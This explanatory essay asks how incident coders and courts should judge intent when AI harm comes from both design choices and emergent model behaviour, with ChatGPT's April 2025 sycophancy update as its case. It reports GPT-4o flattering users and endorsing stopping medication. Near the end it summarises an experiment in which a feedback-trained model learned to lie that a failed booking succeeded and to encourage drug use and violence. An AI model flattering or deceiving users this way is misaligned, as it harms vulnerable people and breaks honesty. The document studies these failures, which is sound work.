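# Coding intent and responsibility when AI harms come from both design choices and unintended model behaviour

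## A harm with two causes: ChatGPT's April 2025 update

When an AI system harms someone, researchers who keep public records of such events want to note what caused the harm and whether anyone intended it, and a court may have to decide who pays. Neither task is especially hard when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters, but both are harder for a joint-cause harm, which requires both a deliberate product choice and a model tendency nobody specified. The choice is often engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how much, how often or how long people use it. The tendency is often sycophancy, where a model agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

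In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. In November, The New York Times published an investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Nearly everything known about what happened inside OpenAI therefore comes from the company or its current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

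### How users' ratings shape a model

To build a chat model, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on a broad set of good answers that people or other models wrote. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI, the signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company weights the signals against each other, so adding one changes how much the others count.

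The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's replies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher if only the older signals count. But if user ratings get 40 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, against 0.72 for the flattering one. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody had written an instruction to flatter.

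OpenAI's diagnosis was more tentative than this sketch. The update also included changes to make better use of memory and fresher data, and the company thought that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The New York Times reported that the teams that analysed the update concluded more simply that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

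Flattery that arises this way is an emergent tendency, a pattern of behaviour that training produces without anyone specifying it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued in Fortune (2025) that nobody can fully solve the problem yet because it is a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable. Experiments on training for user approval are consistent with his argument.

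The update's system prompt, a standing text that a developer puts in front of every conversation, complicates this account. OpenAI replaced the original prompt soon after launch. Fortune reported that a poster known as Pliny had published what he said were the two versions. The earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe"; the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. An instruction to mirror someone's mood does not amount to an instruction to endorse whatever they say. But someone at OpenAI wrote it, so the tendency was specified a little more than the training explanation alone would suggest.

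### Release and rollback

Before a release, OpenAI scores a candidate model on standard sets of test questions, runs safety checks and has experienced staff talk to it at length. It then runs an A/B test, which compares two versions of the model with a small number of users. OpenAI wrote that the scores generally looked good and that the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, so these impressions were the strongest evidence it had against the good results. It launched the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

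The New York Times gave a fuller account of that decision. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and one, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing, but the difference matters when judging what the company knew.

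According to the newspaper, OpenAI used the return rate to help choose between finished versions of the model. The newspaper doesn't describe it as a training reward. This fits OpenAI's own description, which lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests. Users' ratings had already helped to shape the versions being compared. If flattery brings people back, a company that picks models by return rate will tend to pick flattering ones even when its training signals are sound. Four employees also described an automated tool that OpenAI relied on to judge whether people liked their conversations. They said the tool sometimes counted it as a success when the chatbot expressed emotional closeness.

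The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was falling short of its expectations. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said this version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, had more balanced behaviour. But GG was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, meant when he wrote on X that "the last couple of" them had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so in effect OpenAI replaced a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. The New York Times reported that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

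### Four facts inside the word "intent"

Whether OpenAI intended any of this depends on which of four facts "intent" refers to: what the company chose, what goal the choice served, what it knew and when, or what harm followed. People use the word for all four.

There is little dispute that OpenAI chose to add the rating signal, write the system prompt, release HH over its testers' doubts and then go back to GG instead of an older version. The missing sycophancy test is harder to classify, because it may have been more an oversight than a decision. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process, while its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law also lists cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and a reported cut in testing time before the update. It is not clear that these cuts made much difference,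 since the testers did notice something and the company launched anyway.

The goal is more contested. OpenAI said that it wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". When The New York Times asked about return rates, OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which OpenAI had published that August, uses the same phrase. It also says that the company's goal is not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. But a person may return every day because the chatbot helps or because they have come to depend on it. Return rates do not distinguish between the two, so they cannot settle the argument between OpenAI and its critics on their own. The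 New York Times also described an internal memo with a target of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of 2025, but that memo dates from October and is weak evidence of what the company wanted in April. Neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's describes anyone at the company as wanting users to come to harm.

Coders need dates to judge what OpenAI knew when it released the update. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person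 ever had. The same month, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study in which the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the link it found does not show whether heavy use causes poor outcomes or the reverse.

This is strong evidence that people at OpenAI knew in general that chatbots could harm vulnerable users. The evidence that staff recognised HH as sycophantic before the launch is fair, and rests mostly on what a few employees told reporters. Hardly any evidence shows that anyone knew HH would push particular users into a crisis. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and it wrote in May that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The return to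 GG is a separate matter, because by then OpenAI had seen sycophancy at scale and its chief executive was complaining about it in public.

The harm is the hardest of the four to attribute to this update. Users posted replies in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication or, after an hour's conversation, insisted that the user was a divine messenger. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, there were surely more such replies, but HH was live for less than a week. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died, but did not link these cases to the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents have sued OpenAI, died on 11 April according to the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page, two weeks before HH came out.

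Summaries can lose this distinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) includes AI-generated text that attributes three deaths to "the ChatGPT update". A claim about GPT-4o over its whole period of use is easier to defend. By February 2026, when OpenAI was retiring the model, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). The April update is therefore better evidence of how the two causes combine than of the injuries they can produce.

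### The coder's entry and the court's finding

To learn from many such cases, people have to record them in a common form. A taxonomy is a fixed set of labels that lets different people sort risks or harms in the same way and then count them. An incident database is a public collection of reported events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. A coder reads the reports on a case and assigns the labels, though some databases now use a program to do this. Databases may also name the developer, who builds the AI system, and the deployer, who puts it into use. These can be different companies. Around 2020, for example, the app Replika, which let people create chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI was the developer and Replika the deployer. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

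An existing entry in the AI Incident Database shows how a case like this can be coded. *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions* covers ChatGPT's effects on mental health in general, and the New York Times investigation is one of its four attached reports. A program classified the entry using a taxonomy from MIT. It labelled the main cause of the harm "AI" and the intent "Unintentional". The page names OpenAI as developer and deployer, but a reader who sorted the database by its causal labels would not see the return rates or the overruled testers.

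A court works from the claims a plaintiff brings, and neither negligence nor strict liability requires proof that anyone wanted the harm. In negligence, the plaintiff has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so the evidence would be about its conduct: the missing test, the testers' doubts, and the decision to go ahead. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the dispute would be about ChatGPT as users received it.

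Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, pleading negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, as the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reported. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges more than those claims require, calling sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate users into ever deeper conversations. This allegation contradicts OpenAI's earlier statement that the model, after the April update, validated doubts and fuelled anger in ways the company did not intend.

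Suppose a coder and a court both had to assess the launch of HH, using the facts as OpenAI and its employees have given them. The coder has one box for intent. Should the coder enter "intentional", because OpenAI chose the signal and the metric and decided to launch, or "unintentional", because OpenAI's own rules forbade the flattery? And if the court found the launch careless, or the product defective, would that finding answer the coder's question?

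## What it means for a harm to be intended

A coder who has to mark the launch of HH as intentional or unintentional needs to know whether "intentional" means that someone at OpenAI wanted users to come to harm, or only that someone expected it. American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, has long distinguished wanting harm from expecting it, and its distinctions are useful outside court too.

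### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often cite. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers, publishes it. Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm* reproduces the current definition, from section 1 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm (2010). Under that definition, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, explains that the drafters put purpose and knowledge in separate subsections so that courts and legislatures could more easily choose one of them. Some courts do, and Simons cites an Ohio appeals court that did not accept knowledge alone as enough for battery by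 second-hand smoke.

The standard teaching case on knowledge is Garratt v. Dailey, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1955. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair and sat down in it. He then saw that Ruth Garratt was about to sit where the chair had been and tried to push it back, but she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge believed this version and dismissed her claim because Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a clear finding on whether Brian knew with substantial certainty, when he moved the chair, that Garratt would try to sit there. If he knew, he had the intent that battery requires, even if he did not mean to hurt her.

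Awareness of a risk is not enough to establish intent. The Garratt court quoted an older edition of the Restatement, under which a person who realises that an act carries even a "very grave risk" may be negligent or reckless but does not intend the result. Negligence does not require awareness of the risk.

| Grade | State of mind | What it would take in a case of dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
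| Purpose | Acting in order to bring the result about | Staff designed the product to make people dependent |
| Substantial certainty | Knowing that the result is practically sure to follow | Staff knew that people would become dependent, whether or not they wanted it |
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a grave risk one knows about | Staff knew of a serious danger of dependence and launched anyway |
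| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | A careful developer would have tested for dependence, even if nobody at the company thought of it |

MIT's Causal Taxonomy, which codes risks by entity, intent and timing, defines intent by whether the outcome was expected. That is closer to knowledge than to purpose. In California, conscious disregard of other people's safety can count as malice and so lead to punitive damages.

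In tort law, intent refers to the consequences of an act, not the act itself. In Wagner v. State (2005), Utah's Supreme Court gave the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits a person he had no reason to know was there. The hunter intended to pull the trigger but did not intend to shoot anyone. Similarly, OpenAI launched HH deliberately, but that alone does not show that anyone intended the consequences.

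It also matters which consequence a person has to intend. American courts disagree about whether battery requires an intent to harm or offend, or only an intent to touch. Simons thinks the intent to touch is enough, and points out that courts routinely hold practical jokers liable even when they expected the victim to be amused. Similarly, a company that wants users to feel close to its chatbot, and sincerely believes this is good for them, intends the closeness but not the injury. Battery concerns physical contact, so this is only an analogy, but a coder deciding whether "the harm" was intentional faces much the same choice between requiring an intent to injure and requiring only an intent to create closeness.

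### Does a company that wants engagement intend dependence?

People intend the means they choose as well as the ends they want. A dentist who drills a tooth to remove decay intends the drilling, although she has no interest in drilling for its own sake. The soreness afterwards is a side effect, which Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* defines as an outcome that someone knows their behaviour will bring about but does not act in order to bring about. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that it doesn't happen. If the drill fails, the dentist has to try something else, but if the patient feels no soreness, her plan has worked just as well.

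Florida's allegation that OpenAI designed sycophancy to draw users into deeper conversations treats the tendency as a means. A more general argument would cover any company that optimises for engagement, whether or not anyone designed the tendency:

1. The company aims at engagement.
2. Dependence produces engagement.
3. Whoever aims at a result intends whatever produces it.
4. Therefore the company intends dependence.

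The first premise is plausible for many products but contested for OpenAI, which says it watches return rates as a sign of usefulness. If that is right, OpenAI wants its product to be useful and treats return rates as evidence that it is, much as a doctor is pleased when a fever falls because it suggests the patient is recovering. The internal memo with a target for daily users supports the premise better than the return rates do, although it dates from October 2025.

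The second premise is a causal claim that is probably true of some engagement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender system that gets people to start a long video series, which they finish because they have already put in the time, not because they enjoy it. The paper also notes that a system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could gradually change what a person does. The OpenAI and MIT study of heavy users could not establish how much of ChatGPT's use comes from dependence, and this remains unknown.

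The argument fails at its third premise. Suppose a teacher sets weekly tests to raise her pupils' marks, and some of them study harder because the tests frighten them. Their fear produces part of the result, but the teacher intended that fear only if frightening the pupils was part of her plan. A sound version of the premise would be that whoever aims at a result intends the steps by which they plan to reach it. The argument would then need evidence that dependence was part of the company's plan.

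The evidence that OpenAI intended harm is thin. People usually keep track of the means they rely on, but OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy or emotional reliance before release. The strongest evidence of intent is the automated tool that reportedly sometimes scored emotional closeness as a success. But closeness is different from dependence, and nothing public shows that anyone built the tool to reward it. Internal documents could change this assessment if a lawsuit makes them public.

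A weaker conclusion needs less evidence. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that it is enough to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This describes engagement optimisation fairly well, because the company sets a target and lets training, or the choice between finished versions, determine how the system reaches it. On this view, the company is at fault for not caring enough about the means.

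### How people use the word "intentional"

Philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele's 2001 analysis ruled it out, while Michael Bratman's allowed it in some circumstances. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, addressed the dispute by surveying 78 people in a Manhattan public park.

In one experiment, each person read one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and will also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about that effect and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme and the predicted effect follows. Of the people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed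 the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 77 percent said he had not helped it intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and does not care what happens to his soldiers. When his order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70 percent said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise, and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain why people apply the word "intentionally" differently to harmful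 and helpful effects. Mele withdrew his earlier view after reading a draft of Knobe's paper.

The result has held up across other stories, cultures and age groups, according to the review *The Knobe Effect*. Its interpretation is less settled. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, object that the stories people read differed significantly from the abstract description on which Knobe based his interpretation. The stories are also unlike most product launches, because the chairman hears that the harm is certain and says he does not care. Nobody has reported a conversation like that about HH, so it would be a mistake to assume that 82 percent of people would call its effects intentional.

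Still, the experiment should worry designers of incident databases. A coder usually starts from a news report of something terrible, and may call it intentional partly because it was terrible. Time pressure could make this worse. Open Casebook describes a 2008 study by Evelyn Rosset in which adults under time pressure tended to judge actions as intentional, then changed their minds when they had longer to think. None of these studies tested trained coders with a written definition, and having a definition may well reduce the effect. If a form offers "intentional" and "unintentional" without defining them, coders have to rely on their everyday sense of the words.

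### When someone will be hurt but nobody knows who

If purpose is hard to prove, critics of engagement optimisation can argue substantial certainty instead, which requires showing only that the company knew some users would be harmed. This looks easy for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because even very rare outcomes are almost certain to happen to someone.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October, gives estimates of how rare. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate, also 0.15 percent, covered users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not convert these shares into numbers of people.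 The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did so using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users:

- 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent
- 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people with signs of heightened emotional attachment
- 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

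The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Detection is also difficult. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figures also count people who show signs of trouble whatever the cause, and some of ChatGPT's users would be suicidal even if the product did not exist.

Estimating how much harm ChatGPT causes emotionally attached users requires knowing how often it makes them worse, and OpenAI's estimates do not include that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT seriously harms one in every 100,000 of the 1.2 million emotionally attached users in one week, and that the cases are independent. The expected number of victims is 1,200,000 × 0.00001 = 12, and the probability that there are none is (1 − 0.00001)^1,200,000, or about 6 in a million. The company could therefore be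 practically certain of harming someone that week, although each user's risk would be only 0.001 percent. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one victim would fall to about 70 percent, so a claim of near certainty depends heavily on the missing rate.

Comment e of the Restatement limits the substantial certainty test to defendants who know that they will harm a particular victim or "someone within a small class of potential victims within a localized area". More than a million people across the world are neither a small class nor a localised one, so under this rule OpenAI's estimates do not show that it intends the harm, even if they show that some harm is sure to happen.

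The comment agrees with a federal judge's decision in Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco (1997). A truck driver who shared a cab with a heavy smoker sued the maker of the smoker's cigarettes for battery. The judge accepted that the company may have known that smoke would reach some non-smokers, but held that it did not know with substantial certainty that the smoke would touch any particular one. He thought that ruling otherwise would make handgun manufacturers liable for battery too.

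Two New Jersey workplace cases show where knowledge of a danger may become intent. In Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery (2002), an injured employee succeeded against an employer that had disabled a safety device and switched it on only when inspectors were present. In Tomeo v. Thomas Whitesell Construction (2003), an employee who was hurt using a snow blower failed, because knowing the machine's ordinary risks did not make his employer substantially certain that an injury would occur. A developer would be acting much like the employer in Laidlow if it turned off a working safeguard and restored it only for outside evaluators. Neither OpenAI's account of the HH launch nor the newspaper's describes such conduct.

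The main argument for the limit is that it keeps ordinary commerce out of the law of battery. Almost any product that enough people use will injure someone, and Simons thinks it sensible not to hold a manufacturer liable merely for knowing this. A defendant in an accident case can sometimes argue that its conduct did more good than harm, as Open Casebook explains, but intentional torts leave very little room for that argument. Without the limit, a company that sold a useful medicine with a rare, known side effect would have little room to argue that the benefits justified the harm.

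Oddly, this limit means that a company may intend an injury if it knows it will injure one of ten people in a room, but not if it knows it will injure twelve strangers somewhere in the world. Simons calls the comment's solution imperfect but a good start. He also points out that the Restatement on product liability treats statistical knowledge as one reason to hold manufacturers strictly liable, since they choose how much to spend on quality control and know that a predictable number of flawed products will get through. Injured users would not always gain from proving intent, because liability insurance usually does not cover intentional torts.

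The limit may also matter less as companies learn more about individual users. A developer that detects signs of crisis in one person's conversations week after week would be closer to knowing of a particular victim than one that knows only a percentage. A plaintiff would still have to show that the developer knew harm was practically certain to follow. OpenAI published its estimates six months after HH, so they are evidence of what it knew by October 2025 but not of what it knew in April.

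### What a company knows when no one person does

At OpenAI, different teams had different parts of the evidence about HH. If one employee had known everything that mattered, the law would generally treat the company as knowing it too. If each person knew only a part, it is harder to say what the company knew.

The best-known case on combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury to add up what all the employees knew in the course of their work. Under that instruction, if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another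 and C a third, the bank knew all three.

The appeals court approved, reasoning that large companies divide their work and so should not escape liability because no single employee understood the whole. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* warns that without such a rule, managers could deliberately split up information so that nobody knew enough to make the company guilty.

Pooling was only part of the case against the bank, because the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference to its duties as an organisation. Later accounts tend to say that no individual knew all the relevant facts, and Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, says that the employees who knew about the transactions were not the ones who knew the rule. But according to the opinion, a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals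 were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted that head teller of helping the bank to break the law, but on this testimony the court could find that the bank knew without combining what different employees knew.

Courts have since used the doctrine only sporadically, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). The usual objection, made by several critics quoted in NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, is that it punishes negligence as if it were knowledge, when a company whose departments communicate badly may only be careless. The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected pooling employees' knowledge on similar grounds in a case about false claims for government payment. The jury could have found that the contractor SAIC knew its claims were false even if no individual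 had known, or recklessly failed to know, about both the contract and the conflicting business relationships. The court was also sceptical of "collective intent", and repeated its earlier view that employees' separate acts of negligence do not add up to wrongful intent by the company.

Diamantis also points out that combining what employees know does not give a company a conclusion that nobody has drawn. Suppose one bank teller knows about a $5,500 withdrawal, a second knows about another by the same customer, and a third employee knows that withdrawals totaling more than $10,000 must be reported. The bank then has all three facts, but not the conclusion that it must file a report. He proposes that courts consider how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and whether similar companies do so. The less effort needed and the more common the practice, the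 more readily a court should find that the company knew.

This is a helpful way to think about HH, although Diamantis was writing about criminal law. Pooling would give OpenAI knowledge of the return rates, the testers' doubts and the findings on heavy use, but not the conclusion that this version would hurt people. Some of the connections would have been easy to make, since the staff who worried about sycophancy and those who favoured HH were assessing the same model at the same time. Anthropic's 2022 sycophancy evaluation shows that at least one competitor was already looking for the problem. These facts make a fair case that OpenAI knew, as a company, that HH was sycophantic. They are much weaker evidence that it knew HH would cause a mental health crisis, and they do not show that anyone's purpose was to make users dependent.

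### Intent without a mind

A coder can also ask what the model was trying to do. Some researchers have defined intent for AI systems without making any claim about consciousness or inner experience. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Training on users' ratings, for example, can give a model an incentive to flatter. But a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training. They therefore say that a system has intent when it can "be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They aim to separate systematic patterns of behaviour from those that arise by chance.

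Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, had other options, and expected it to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative, given its model of the world. This leaves open which of the action's consequences the system intended. Henry Ashton's basic definition, which draws on criminal law, deals with results. A system intended a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from the result.

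Ashton's conditions give different results for approval and dependence. A chatbot that flatters someone could have replied frankly, can see that the person is pleased, and was rewarded in training for pleasing people. If it also foresaw that the person would be pleased, it intended to win approval. Dependence develops over weeks, mostly outside the conversation, and it is far less clear that the model could recognise or foresee it. Dependence would benefit the model if training rewarded return rates, but no account describes such a reward. HH might therefore have intended to please people without intending to make them dependent.

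Foresight and benefit are hard to check because they depend on the system's goals and its model of the world, and researchers cannot simply read either off from a language model. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help. They also suggest a behavioural test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, in which researchers change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. For example, researchers could give a chatbot users who dislike praise. If it kept flattering them, the flattery would look like a habit, whereas finding another way to win them over would look more like planning.

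The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) apply Carroll and colleagues' definition to separate these techniques from incidental manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to find intent outside the model: the designers' intention, the intention of the product or service, the user's intention, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The last is foreseeability, which belongs to negligence, so two people could both call a system's manipulation intentional and mean different things.

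A finding that a model intended to manipulate someone would not excuse the company that built it. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictably those systems behave.

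## What it means for a harmful tendency to be emergent

A developer that did not intend a harm may also argue that it could not have prevented the harm, because the tendency that caused it emerged from training. The strength of that argument depends on whether "emerged" means that nobody specified the tendency, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody could have predicted it.

### Unspecified, unpredicted and unpredictable

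A tendency is unspecified if nobody asked for it, either in an instruction to the model or in the signals that score its answers. Every emergent tendency is unspecified by definition. Such a tendency is also unpredicted if the developer did not expect it before release, and unpredictable if nobody could have expected it with the knowledge and tests available at the time. If a cook leaves raw chicken in the sun without thinking of salmonella, the resulting food poisoning is unspecified, because the recipe did not call for it, and unpredicted, because the cook did not expect it. It is still predictable, because other cooks know that raw chicken left in the heat can make people ill.

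The fact that a developer did not specify a harmful tendency excuses very little, because developers specify almost none of a language model's behaviour in detail. Nobody writes out how a chatbot should console someone after a divorce, whether it does so well or badly. If nobody predicted the tendency, that may only mean that nobody looked for it. A developer who took care could be excused only if the tendency was unpredictable, since more care would not have revealed it. Even then, it is fair to ask whether a careful company would give hundreds of millions of people a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

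The date of a prediction also matters. Researchers had documented sycophancy in language models by 2022. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on thumbs-up ratings could produce flattery and much worse (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). OpenAI's update that added a
similar training signal came five months later, in April 2025. By then a developer could still say that it had not specified the tendency, and perhaps that its staff had not expected it, but it could not say that the tendency was unknown.

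Whether a harm is predictable depends on how specifically it is described. Someone who knows the literature can predict that training on approval will probably make a model more flattering, but not which user it will encourage to stop taking medication. Developers and their critics can misunderstand each other when one side is describing the particular injury and the other the general tendency.

### From raters' preferences to flattery

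Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this makes a model more sycophantic. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow their analysis:

1. A user states something false. Raters see one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, and 62 percent of them prefer the one that agrees.
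2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers so as to reproduce the raters' choices. In the standard version, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49 in favour of agreeing.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes.
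4. Suppose the model originally agreed with the false statement 30 percent of the time. With β = 1 it now agrees 41 percent of the time, and with β = 4 it agrees 75 percent of the time.

The raters may simply have liked a supportive tone, and the engineers only trained the system to reproduce the raters' preferences. The training heavily reinforced a modest bias until it became a strong tendency.

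The same arithmetic can reduce sycophancy. If raters prefer corrections, harder training makes them more common. Even if raters prefer agreement in most cases, training may not increase it, because a few answers that they overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many mild preferences. And if the original model almost never agrees with a false statement, training has hardly anything to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model produce several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies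 made sycophancy more common where the reward favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction.

Before training on a reward, a developer can therefore measure whether it favours sycophancy, which makes it hard to call this simple kind of sycophancy unpredictable. The analysis dates from 2026, but reward models and test questions about sycophancy existed well before then.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may favour answers that share their misconceptions. If this is right, thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users are a riskier signal than paid raters' judgements, since users nearly always rate replies to their own messages.

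Rewarding engagement works the same way, but with minutes of use or return visits instead of ratings. Training reinforces whatever keeps people talking, which could be good advice but could also be flattery, a cliffhanger or a plea not to leave. The same applies to choosing between finished models partly by return rate, as OpenAI reportedly did with HH.

### Training a model on thumbs-up ratings

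Williams and colleagues tested how far this selection can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They chose four kinds of conversation because they expected trouble in them:

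- In therapy-like chats, where users wanted support for a harmful desire, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
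- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

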